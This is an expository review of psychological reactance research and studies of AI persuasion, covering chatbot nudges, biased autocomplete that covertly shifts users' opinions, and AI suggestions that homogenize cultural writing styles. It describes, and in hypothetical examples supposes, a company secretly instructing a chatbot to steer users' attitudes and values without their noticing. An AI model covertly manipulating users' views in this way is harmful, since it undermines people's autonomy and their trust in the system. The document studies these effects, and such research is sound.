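# Psychological reactance, backfire effects and the persuasion of values by AI

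## Beliefs, attitudes, values and the ways people respond to persuasion

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone is threatening or taking away. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966 to explain why people resist persuasion and sometimes end up further from the persuader's position than they began. The idea now also applies to AI systems, because the same chatbot can talk privately with people in many countries and fit its arguments to each of them. Such a system might change what people value without their feeling pushed, or they might resist once they noticed. Whether they resist depends partly on what the system is meant to change, and partly on what counts as resistance.

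### Beliefs, attitudes and values

Suppose a school proposes to ban phones during the day and asks parents for their opinion. One mother thinks that phones distract pupils a little. This is a belief, a claim about how things are, and evidence could show that it is wrong. She is mildly against the ban, which is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of one particular thing. She opposes it because she holds that people, children included, should make their own choices. This is a value, a general and fairly stable standard of what is good or right that guides many particular judgements. She applies the same standard to her son's bedtime, her employer's dress code and seat belt laws.

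Many researchers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include independence of thought and action, security, tradition and conformity. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) separates values from attitudes by their breadth. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, while an attitude usually concerns a single action, object or situation. (He classes values as a kind of belief closely tied to feeling, but here "belief" means only a belief about facts.) He also says that people rank their values by importance. Most people care about both independence and obedience but differ in which they put first. A change in values is therefore a change in this ranking. If the mother came to rank obedience above independence, her values would have changed, even if she still disliked the phone ban.

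Attitudes can also change while values stay the same, because several values bear on any one attitude. She could come to support the ban without changing her values, and another parent might oppose it because they value security and want to be able to reach their child in an emergency. Schwartz therefore calls it hazardous to infer people's values from their answers to questions about particular issues. He gives the example of a well-known survey that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with that of creating more jobs, the number of people classed as materialists rose or fell substantially, depending on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time. This could happen without anyone's values changing. Likewise, an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's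 opinions on a policy is evidence about their attitudes, but only weak evidence about their values.

Psychologists expect values to be the harder of the two to change. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, give several reasons. People treat their values as central to who they are, remember events that fit those values, and forget or reinterpret events that do not. They also seldom think about their values, and so seldom question them. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, add that people are mostly satisfied with the values they have. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* suggests that the values a person ranks highest may be the hardest to change by deliberate intervention. However, its data show an exception for benevolence, which does not become more stable as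 people rank it higher.

Some evidence suggests that values are easier to change than expected. *Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) reports that people's values changed when they were asked to analyse their reasons for holding them, but not when the experimenters gave them supporting reasons. People may therefore have few defences ready for a value that nobody has challenged. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, most of them on university students, and concluded that researchers can induce value change. Only two of the experiments measured values again weeks later, one after four weeks and the other after three months. Bardi and Goodwin think that most single changes fade, because people return to their ordinary lives and their old priorities continue to shape what they notice and do. They also expect direct persuasion to meet more resistance over values than over attitudes.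 Values are therefore probably hard to change through open argument, and any change is probably hard to sustain.

### Four responses to a message

Suppose the mother rates her support for the ban at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. She then reads a chatbot's case for the ban, which recommends a position of 80. If the case had come from a source she trusted and she had felt no pressure, she would have moved to 52. That move would count as acceptance, although it covers less than a third of the distance to 80. She might instead stop at 46, stay at 40 or fall to 34.

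Researchers who study advice have a measure for this, the weight of advice:

weight = (final position − initial position) ÷ (recommended position − initial position)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The mother's four possible responses have these scores.

| Final position | Response | Movement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Acceptance | +12 | 0.30 |
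| 46 | Discounting | +6 | 0.15 |
| 40 | No movement | 0 | 0 |
| 34 | Boomerang | −6 | −0.15 |

A weight of 0.30 is quite ordinary. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets from more than 17,000 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded expert. The tasks involved numerical estimates, such as the distance between two cities, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to how people treat advice about a school rule, let alone about how to live.

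Only the fall to 34 is a boomerang effect, meaning movement away from the position that the message supports. A backfire effect is a boomerang in factual belief, as when a correction leaves someone surer of the false claim. People loosely call all three disappointing outcomes "backlash", but the difference matters even to a campaigner who had hoped for 52. Conversations that end at 46 each gain the campaigner a little and add up to a slow success over millions of conversations, whereas those that end at 34 add up to a failure.

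An unchanged attitude is hard to interpret, because a dull or confusing message can leave people where they were without anyone resisting it. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) distinguishes this simple lack of change from motivated resistance, in which people actively try to keep their present attitude. It lists three possible motives for resisting: a threat to freedom, reluctance to change and concern about deception.

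Averages also hide some of this. According to *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people who receive advice often do not adjust at all, occasionally go part of the way and sometimes adopt it fully. If a group starts at 40 and then averages 46, hardly anyone may have moved six points, since half the group could have stayed at 40 while the other half went to 52. An average that stays at 40 could also hide a real boomerang, with half the group rising to 46 and the other half falling to 34.

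### Why discounting and reactance predict different results

Now suppose the mother learns that the chatbot's owner sells lockable phone pouches to schools. If she discounts the message, she gives it less weight because she thinks its source is biased. Her distrust justifies, at most, giving it no weight, which puts her back at 40. It gives her no reason to dislike the ban more than she did before she read anything.

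In practice she would probably stop short of 40. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount advice from biased advisers less than they should, even when they know about the conflict of interest. Sah (2012) likewise writes that clearly biased advice often still affects judgement, although some people discount it too heavily.

Reactance has no such floor. The push itself bothers a reactant person, and she can show that she is still free to decide by moving away from the position someone is pressing on her. She may end up below her starting point, at 34, but Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, thought that reactance more often weakens persuasion than reverses it. A result of 46 or 40 therefore fits both explanations, and only a result below 40 counts clearly against plain discounting.

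Sensenig and Brehm's experiment shows how researchers can separate the two. They told female students at Duke University that they would write essays on five issues, the first being whether federal aid to church-run schools should end. Each student then received a note, supposedly from another participant, about which side to take. The note always named the side she already favoured. In the control group, it was polite: "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you." In the other groups, the sender announced a decision for both of them. Some of these students expected the sender to decide one issue, and others expected the sender to decide all five.

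On a 31-point scale, the students with the polite note moved 1.37 points further toward their side. Those who expected one order moved 0.27 points away from it, but their difference from the control group could easily be chance. Those who expected five moved 4.17 points away. The orders contained no argument that students could have found unconvincing, and a student who ignored her note would have stayed where she was. A low opinion of the sender doesn't seem to explain the result either, since the groups gave her similar ratings for likability and competence.

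That last check is important because people can also move backwards for reasons unrelated to freedom. The mother might reason that if a company with so much to gain can offer only poor arguments, the case for the ban must be weaker than she had thought. That inference would bring her to 34. Reactance predicts a boomerang and simple discounting does not, but showing that reactance produced it requires further evidence, such as anger or a sense of pressure.

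### Control groups and effect sizes

Opinions drift, and people do not mark a scale in exactly the same place twice. In Sensenig and Brehm's control group, 30% of the students moved away from their assigned side, although the note they received was courteous and agreed with them. Among the students who expected five orders, 63% moved away. Without the control group, a reader might have attributed the whole 63% to pressure.

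A control group consists of people who go through the same procedure without the element being tested. Researchers assign people to groups at random so that the groups are alike on average and any later difference beyond chance comes from that element. If parents who read the chatbot's case fall from 40 to 34, but parents who read nothing also fall to 34 because of a news story about a pupil who could not call for help, the chatbot has had no effect. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* allows a backfire effect to be measured against either a control group or people's own answers before the message, but the control group is more reliable when opinion is already changing.

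What the control group receives also matters. Comparing a forceful message with no message shows whether it moved people toward or away from its position, while comparing it with a polite version shows how much the forceful wording changed its effect. If parents score 52 after a polite message, 46 after a forceful one and 40 after none, the forceful message raised scores by six points, which is six fewer than the polite one did.

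Studies use different scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect size, d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from the average. In *Hotels re-explored*, people who read a standard appeal to reuse hotel towels had an average reactance score of 2.89, while those who read an appeal about conserving resources averaged 2.59. The standard deviation was about 0.70, so d was 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43.

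Multiplying d by the standard deviation converts it back into points. If parents' marks on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a d of 0.43 means about 11 points, and the six-point shift from 40 to 46 is a d of 0.24. If the parents mostly agree and the standard deviation is only 12, the same six points become a d of 0.5. The choice of standard deviation can change d even within a single study. In Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, attitude change differed by 5.54 points between the control and five-order groups. That difference is a d of about 1.0 when divided by the standard deviation of the students' changes, but about 0.8 when divided by the standard deviation of their initial attitudes.

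### Three views of persuasion by AI

A freedom threat is a person's perception that someone is trying to restrict what they may do or think. It can arise even when that someone is on their side, as the note-sender at Duke was. Identity defence is when people reject a message because it seems to attack their group or come from the group's opponent. It can occur without any pressure.

Research supports three different expectations about how a persuasive AI would affect someone like the mother. On the backlash view, she ends at 40 or below, because people resist pressure, and covert influence once they discover it, strongly enough to defeat its purpose. This view draws on the reactance research that Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) review in *Don't Tread on Me*. On the covert-influence view, she doesn't resist influence she doesn't notice, so it can shift her attitudes and eventually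 her values. Bardi and Goodwin leave this possibility open in their account of how values change through repeated, unnoticed cues. On the modest-updating view, she moves a few points toward the arguments she hears, and reversals are rare. This fits *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, in which Guess and Coppock (2018) looked for backlash in three survey experiments and found none.

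## The view that perceived pressure provokes resistance

The backlash view explains resistance with the model of reactance that Brehm published in 1966. On this model, people can resist a message that is true, well argued and even in line with what they already think, because they are defending their right to decide for themselves. Stronger pressure threatens that right more and so provokes more resistance.

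### Brehm's model

*Don't Tread on Me* breaks the model into four steps. The first is a freedom, something people know they can do and feel capable of doing. The mother in the phone-ban example believes she is free to make up her own mind about the ban. The second is a threat to that freedom, such as a chatbot telling her that any responsible parent must support the ban. The threat arouses reactance, the third step, which drives her to restore the freedom, the fourth. A threat need not be hostile, since even a favour can arouse reactance if the recipient feels obliged to return it.

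The most direct way to restore a freedom is to use it. After American states raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, one study found that college students who were now too young to drink legally drank more. People who cannot do the forbidden thing themselves may watch or encourage others who do it, come to want it more, or turn against whoever threatened their freedom. The psychologist Stephen Worchel adds in *Reactance Theory* that people can regain a sense of freedom by seeing a member of their own group regain it.

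Opinions are unusual because people can restore their freedom to choose them without anyone noticing. Sensenig and Brehm point out that their students had to write the assigned essay whatever they privately thought, and had no reason to expect the note-sender to learn their views. Moving away from the assigned side could only make the essay harder to write, but it was one of the few ways a student could show herself that she was still free to choose her opinion.

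In Brehm's theory, people must first expect to have a choice before a threat to it can provoke resistance. *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms* (Eyres, 1974) describes an experiment in which Hammock and Brehm asked children to rank nine chocolate bars, then gave each child the bar he or she had ranked third, while the fourth-ranked bar lay beside it. Children who had expected to choose then ranked the bar they received lower and the one they missed higher, but those who had never expected a choice did not. By the same logic, someone who asks a chatbot to pick a restaurant has given up the choice and has little freedom to defend, while someone who asks it only for information about a school policy still expects to draw her own conclusion.

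Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, report a 2012 finding by Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons that people rationalise a restriction that is sure to take effect but show reactance to one that might not. Persuasion, unlike some laws or compulsory school curricula, is never sure to take effect, because the listener can always refuse.

### What makes reactance stronger

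Brehm expected reactance to grow with the importance of the threatened freedom. In a 1962 experiment that Eyres describes, participants were about to choose between two tasks when another supposed participant announced, "I think we should both do task A (or B)." Participants who believed their choice would reveal something about their personality were somewhat more likely to pick the other task than those who thought they were helping with a pilot study.

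Reactance also depends on the size of the threat. Worchel describes an experiment in which Brehm and Weinraub placed a toy behind a high or low barrier and gave two-year-olds access to another toy, which was either similar or different. Children were most likely to go for the toy behind the barrier when the barrier was high and the other toy was different. Experiments with adults have also found that more severe threats arouse more reactance.

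A threat to one freedom can also threaten others. Brehm and two colleagues asked people to rank six films and later offered them either all six or only their three favourites. The experimenter then said that each person's second choice had not arrived. People who had lost one option in three raised the missing film in their rankings more often than people who had lost one in six. Sensenig and Brehm applied the same idea to future threats by leading some students to expect five orders instead of one. In their earlier experiment, published in 1966, people were less likely to choose a task when someone told them to, but expecting further orders made no difference.

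The evidence for these rules is uneven. According to *Don't Tread on Me*, researchers have done little further work on the proportion of freedoms threatened, and some of that work contradicts Brehm. Reactance also depends on the listener's state of mind. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain, while people who felt uncertain reacted no more to it than to a supportive one. Culture influences which freedoms people defend. Steindl and colleagues report that people who see themselves as independent react more to threats to their personal freedom, while people who define themselves through their relationships react more to threats to their group's freedom.

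Supporters of the backlash view infer from the importance rule that people should defend their values especially strongly. People treat their values as part of who they are, so the freedom to choose them should matter more than the freedom to hold an opinion about phones. The inference is reasonable, but the experiments behind the rule used tasks and toys, and neither measured values.

### Experiments in which opinions reversed

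Displaced anger is one rival explanation for the reversal among Sensenig and Brehm's students who expected five orders. A student who could not answer back might have taken out her annoyance on the church-run schools in the question by deciding they should lose their federal money. That would explain why supporters of the funding moved 5.38 points against it. But opponents moved 2.79 points toward funding the schools, which is hard to explain as hostility to them.

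The students who expected five orders also differed widely from one another. The standard deviation of their changes was about 8.3 points, compared with 3.0 among those with the polite note. Some moved a long way from their assigned side, while more than a third did not move away from it at all.

Eyres, then a master's student at Memorial University in Newfoundland, tried to reproduce the result with 100 students and a question about the Canadian armed forces. He varied how forceful the note was and how many notes the students expected, and he added a group that received no note. A week after first giving their opinions, the students who received no note had moved 3.7 points away from the side they first took. This was probably regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give a fairly strong answer once to give a milder one next time. None of the groups that received notes differed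 reliably from the group that received none.

Among Eyres's students who expected five notes, those with a forceful first note moved 1.3 points further from their original side than those with a polite one, compared with 5.54 points in the original experiment. But his groups had only ten students each, so this comparison could easily have missed an effect as large as the original. In a second experiment, with eight students per group, he measured opinions twice in a single session, as Sensenig and Brehm had. Students who expected one order moved 3.4 points toward the position in the note, and those who expected five moved 0.4 points toward it, so expecting more orders may have reduced their agreement but did not reverse it.

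Regression to the mean cannot easily explain the original result, because it should affect randomly assigned groups alike. In Eyres's second experiment, the group without a note also moved by only 0.1 points. Together, the two studies give reasonable support to the idea that orders reduce agreement, but much weaker support to the idea that they reverse it.

Other researchers have reported that pressure can reverse a message's intended effect, at least in experiments designed to provoke reversals. Worchel and Brehm (1970) found that an audience was more likely to adopt a position when the speaker told them they could not. Bessarabova (2010) compared messages that threatened freedom strongly or weakly, with and without a closing reminder that the choice was the reader's. Her design included control groups, and the strongly threatening messages produced a boomerang effect on both attitudes and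 intentions. Bensley and Wu (1991) found that students drank more after forceful messages against alcohol than after mild ones, though that comparison does not show that they drank more than they would have with no message.

### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought of reactance as a hypothetical state that researchers could not measure directly. This left the theory open to a charge of circularity, because researchers inferred reactance from a boomerang effect and then used reactance to explain that effect. In 2005, the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen found a way to look for reactance at a stage before the final attitude.

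In the method that Steindl and colleagues describe, participants read a message and rated four statements about it, namely that it threatened their freedom to choose, tried to make a decision for them, tried to manipulate them and tried to pressure them. They also rated how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they felt, and wrote down the thoughts that had come to mind. Independent raters then classified each thought as supportive, neutral or negative. The mother might rate herself as irritated and write, "Who are you to tell me how to raise my son?"

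Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of how a message affects attitudes: through negative thoughts alone, through anger alone, through each separately, or through a single state of which both are signs. The last account fitted best in both of their studies, and a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies reached the same conclusion. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested the order of events with 955 people and found that a sequence from perceived threat to reactance fitted better than the alternatives.

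The measure can mistake ordinary disagreement for reactance. A parent who calmly writes that nobody has shown that phone bans improve grades has also had a negative thought, but she may not feel pushed. Anger and perceived threat are therefore better evidence of reactance than negative thoughts alone, and a study that reports only counterarguments may be measuring ordinary disagreement.

Some psychologists also treat reactance as a personality trait, a lasting tendency to see situations as threats to one's freedom and react against them. A common questionnaire for this trait includes the statement "I find contradicting others stimulating." In a 2024 study that *Don’t Tread on Me* describes, a message presenting COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory aroused more reactance than one presenting it as voluntary, but only among people who scored higher on the trait. Critics reply that trait questionnaires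 explain little of people's behavior and may mostly measure how much negative emotion they feel. If the trait is real, the same message could persuade most people a little and move a minority in the opposite direction.

### How much persuasion is lost

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Journal of Communication*, combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results varied widely between studies but mostly followed the sequence the theory predicts, in which threatening language makes readers feel threatened, which provokes reactance and makes the message less persuasive. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and reduced persuasion was consistent but fairly weak. Adding more threatening phrases also did not reliably make readers feel more threatened.

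A separate meta-analysis of 33 studies, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), reports the strength of these links as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. More threatening language correlated with reactance overall at 0.20, with anger at 0.21 and with negative thoughts at 0.17. Persuasion correlated with anger at −0.23 and with negative thoughts at −0.18.

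If forceful wording affects persuasion only by making people angry, multiplying the two correlations gives its effect on persuasion:

0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05

The same calculation for negative thoughts gives −0.03. Anger and negative thoughts tend to occur together, so adding the two figures would count some of the effect twice. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a correlation of −0.05 is a difference of about two and a half points between two groups of equal size. A mother who would have scored 52 after a polite message would score about 49 or 50 after a forceful one.

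This estimate assumes the simple chain is right. Part of the correlation between anger and persuasion may exist because people who already disagreed with a message were angrier about it, in which case anger itself reduces persuasion even less than estimated. Imprecise measurement biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because it makes real links look weaker than they are. A sentence containing "must" is also a small threat compared with discovering that a company has secretly spent months trying to change one's values.

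The threat would have to be much larger to make a real difference. Suppose that discovering a covert campaign had a correlation of 0.6 with anger, nearly three times the figure for forceful wording, and that anger reduced persuasion as much as before. The loss would then be about seven points, enough to erase a six-point gain but only part of a twelve-point gain. Discovery would reverse a successful campaign only if the resulting anger reduced persuasion more than it did in these studies, or if some other reaction added to the loss.

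### Recognising persuasion

One possible explanation for this resistance is distrust. Over their lives, people learn how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright called this understanding "persuasion knowledge" and argued that using it changes what a persuader's actions mean to people. A shop assistant's compliment sounds friendly until the customer realises it is part of a sales technique. Similarly, a woman might find a chatbot's questions about her son considerate until she learns that it was looking for an argument that would persuade her.

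Persuasion knowledge explains why discovering an attempt to persuade could matter even when the message itself was gentle. It does not imply that the person will turn further against the view being promoted. She might discount what she heard, look for better information or decide that the advice was sound anyway. Distrust and a sense of threat can occur together, and Dillard and Shen's questionnaire includes the feeling that the message "tried to manipulate me" in its measure of perceived threat.

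Older experiments tested what happens when people know in advance that someone will try to persuade them. According to *Don’t Tread on Me*, people tend to oppose a position more when they perceive a strong intention to persuade. But Wood and Quinn (2003) explain in *Forewarned and forearmed* that warnings can have other effects. People who feel that their existing views are threatened may prepare to resist, but others shift toward the message before they hear it, because giving way later would make them feel gullible. Those who want to seem open-minded may adopt a more moderate position.

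People may also resist a persuader who hides something. In a 1970 experiment by Jones and Brehm, participants read a one-sided case for the prosecution, supposedly written by a law student. It persuaded participants less if they had first learned that the case was not clear-cut and that the student had known all the facts. They may have resented losing the chance to weigh both sides, as reactance theory suggests, but they may also have sensibly discounted an incomplete account.

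These experiments only partly fit the backlash view. A warning gives people time to prepare, but people who discover covert persuasion afterwards have already taken in the arguments and may have changed their minds. Experiments in which people learn that a chatbot was instructed to persuade them are a closer test of the view.

### Reactance to a chatbot

Brehm developed his theory for pressure from other people and from circumstances, so it was unclear whether people would feel pushed by software. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested this in *Polite But Boring?* with 158 people in the United States. Participants imagined being someone who had resolved to live differently but was about to break that resolution, such as a person with high blood pressure planning a fast-food dinner. They told a chatbot what they intended to do, and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated a reply of one or two sentences.

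The chatbot gave one group direct orders and another polite suggestions. With the third group, it seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself. For example, it called buying a television "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase" and then suggested holding off. Participants rated their reactions from 1 to 7.

| Chatbot's style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
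| Direct orders | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Polite suggestions | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Apparent slips | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

Software can therefore arouse reactance, and direct orders aroused noticeably more of it than polite suggestions, scoring 0.77 standard deviations higher on threat to freedom and 0.70 higher on anger. But even the direct chatbot's average scores on both measures were well below the middle of the scale, so most participants were not very angry. The experiment measured how persuasive participants found the chatbot while they played a role, and it had no group without feedback, so it cannot show whether an order would have pushed anyone further toward the fast food.

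The result for the apparent slips is the most relevant to covert persuasion. After each slip, the chatbot made a suggestion about as mild as the polite ones, yet people felt as threatened as they did by direct orders. Supporters of the backlash view could argue that a glimpse of the chatbot's real opinion was enough to make people feel pushed. But the slips were also rather rude, which may account for part of the effect.

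### The prediction for covert AI persuasion

Suppose a chatbot moves the mother from 40 to 52 on the phone ban over several weeks without her noticing. She then learns that the company that owns it had instructed it to promote the ban. If she only discounts what it told her, she should go back no further than 40. On the backlash view, she ends up below 40, angry with the company and more suspicious of the next person who recommends the ban.

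The theory gives several reasons to expect a strong reaction. She has probably asked the same chatbot about her son's diet, his homework and her own job, so evidence that it steered her on one subject suggests it may have steered her on the others. She is in a similar position to the students who expected five orders. Her anger could also outlast the discovery. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed in 2025 that one threat to freedom makes people more sensitive to the next, as long as their reactance to the first has not faded.

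Other people might react as well. Steindl and colleagues describe experiments in which people showed reactance after seeing or reading about a restriction on someone else. Their heart rates also rose, but later than when the restriction applied to them. A parent who had never used the chatbot could therefore become angry on the mother's behalf. One discovery could affect far more people than the original persuasion did.

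Under Brehm's model, the mother has no reason to resist if she never learns why the chatbot kept bringing up phones, because reactance requires a perceived threat. Research on how to avoid reactance suggests that people can miss an attempt to persuade them quite easily. *Don't Tread on Me* describes a 1962 experiment in which smokers heard a message playing down the link between smoking and lung cancer. They agreed with it more when they thought they were overhearing someone who did not know they were there. In another study, women who watched a television drama about teenage pregnancy saw less of an attempt to persuade them than women who watched a news programme on the subject. The drama's viewers also showed less reactance and were more inclined to practise safe sex.

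## The view that unnoticed AI influence avoids resistance

The covert-influence view builds on Brehm's point that reactance requires a perceived threat. The smokers who thought they were overhearing a stranger knew that the opinion was someone else's, whereas an AI system that finishes a person's sentence may not seem to have an opinion.

### Influence without a visible persuader

Suppose the mother writes to the school about the phone ban. She types "Phones in class", and an AI writing assistant suggests the rest of the sentence in grey, "make it harder for pupils to concentrate." She half agrees, so she presses tab to accept it. Nobody has told her what to think, and she could have kept typing instead. The assistant seems to be helping her write an email she had already chosen to write.

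Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, call this "latent persuasion". A language model produces some opinions more often than others, which makes those opinions easier to express, whereas in ordinary persuasion somebody composes a message and delivers it to an audience. The researchers compare latent persuasion to default options, such as a box already ticked on a form, but they think it is harder to detect. A ticked box is visible, but even a model's developers may not know which opinions it produces more often, and the bias may be accidental.

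The argument also applies to assistants that answer questions. If the mother asks why schools ban phones, any answer must include some reasons and leave out others. Because she asked, she is unlikely to feel pushed. Experiments on moral advice and online shopping test such assistants more directly, but the main evidence for the covert-influence view comes from autocomplete.

Supporters of the view also worry about scale, since millions of people may write with the same model. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on the main experiments, points out in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election.

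### Experiments with biased autocomplete

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions towards its position with an effect size of d = 0.22, and the critical one did so with d = 0.19.

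The researchers had deliberately picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views. They could not tell how much of the shift came from writing with the assistant and how much from reading one side of the argument. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues examined both issues in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026).

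*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before starting. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

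On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, the same amount the mother moved when she accepted the chatbot's case for the ban.

The list of arguments had a smaller effect, so the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. On the covert-influence view, the list had less effect because a list of one-sided arguments looks more like an attempt to persuade than autocomplete does. But the difference may also have arisen because the autocomplete group saw the arguments one at a time, while they were looking for something to say, and could put them straight into their essays.

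Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggested text. These people chose not to use the suggestions, so they may have differed from the unaided group. However, in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Those who accepted none probably started out further from the AI's position than average, which makes their shift toward it more striking.

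The second experiment used more divisive topics. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, asked each to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view," for example, the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. On average, people who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier positions toward the AI's, while those who wrote unaided did not, so the suggestions did not backfire overall.

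According to Science News, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. The question about balance is an imperfect test of whether people noticed the slant, because someone who already opposes the death penalty could see that every suggestion opposes it too and still find them reasonable. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of the people whose views matched the assistant's thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views clashed with it. More than half of the second group still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

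### Why people might adopt views they helped to write

Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 study, told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, and offered three possibilities. A person who has written something she did not quite believe may adjust her opinion to remove the contradiction, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. She may instead infer her opinion from what she has written, as an observer would. Or the AI's arguments may still be fresh in her mind when she answers the survey. In that case the effect would probably fade soon, but the experiments measured opinions only in the short term.

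In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about social media with a biased AI assistant, then played back each session and asked what they had been thinking. People normally begin by searching their memory for something to say, but the assistant's suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writers had finished searching. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one recalled. "I'm reading the sentence."

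Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than working out what they thought about the subject. Many accepted anything that did not contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". After accepting a sentence, writers often reworded it or added an experience of their own, but kept its central idea. Bhat and colleagues call this sequence "reactive writing".

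By the end, a writer may have come up with her own reasons for an idea that came from the assistant. Bhat and colleagues connect this with theories of self-persuasion, which hold that arguments people produce or develop themselves influence them more than arguments from others, especially when they feel free to choose. The writers in their study did feel free, and one said, "I have my free will, I hope," explaining that he or she could always take a sentence back. This is the strongest point for the covert-influence view, because the feeling of control that prevents reactance may also make the persuasion more effective.

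Reactive writing could also explain why people who accept no suggested text still change their minds, since a suggestion can influence what they write about even if they type every word themselves. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the text into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of that topic appearing in the essay by about four, and the odds of it appearing in text that people had typed themselves by 1.65.

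Those figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, since it based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who began writing about bullying would have seen more suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. It remains untested whether people who took up more of the suggested topics also changed their opinions more.

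### Influence that nobody intends

The researchers in these experiments biased the assistant on purpose, but *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025; first released in 2024) tested autocomplete from GPT-4o with no instruction to favour any culture. The participants, 60 Indians and 58 Americans, wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided and others used the autocomplete. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas.

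With autocomplete, the average similarity in meaning between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. Indians moved toward the Americans' unaided style (d = 0.22) more than Americans moved toward the Indians' (d = 0.12). A statistical model correctly predicted the writer's country for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of those written with AI. For the emails, which contained no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The content also changed. One Indian who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who wrote with AI described gifts, new clothes and family gatherings.

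Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The tests of similarity treated thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote them. Indians' actual preferences also showed little sign of change. Nearly the same proportion chose Christmas as their favourite festival whether they wrote unaided (three of 24) or with AI (five of 36).

Later studies have found that AI can shift people's writing toward either culture's style. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked 175 Japanese and American workers to write difficult emails to a supervisor in their own language. Each wrote one email without AI, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The direct draft made Japanese emails much more direct, and the apologetic draft made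 American emails much more apologetic. Drafts closer to people's usual style had little effect, partly because there was less to change.

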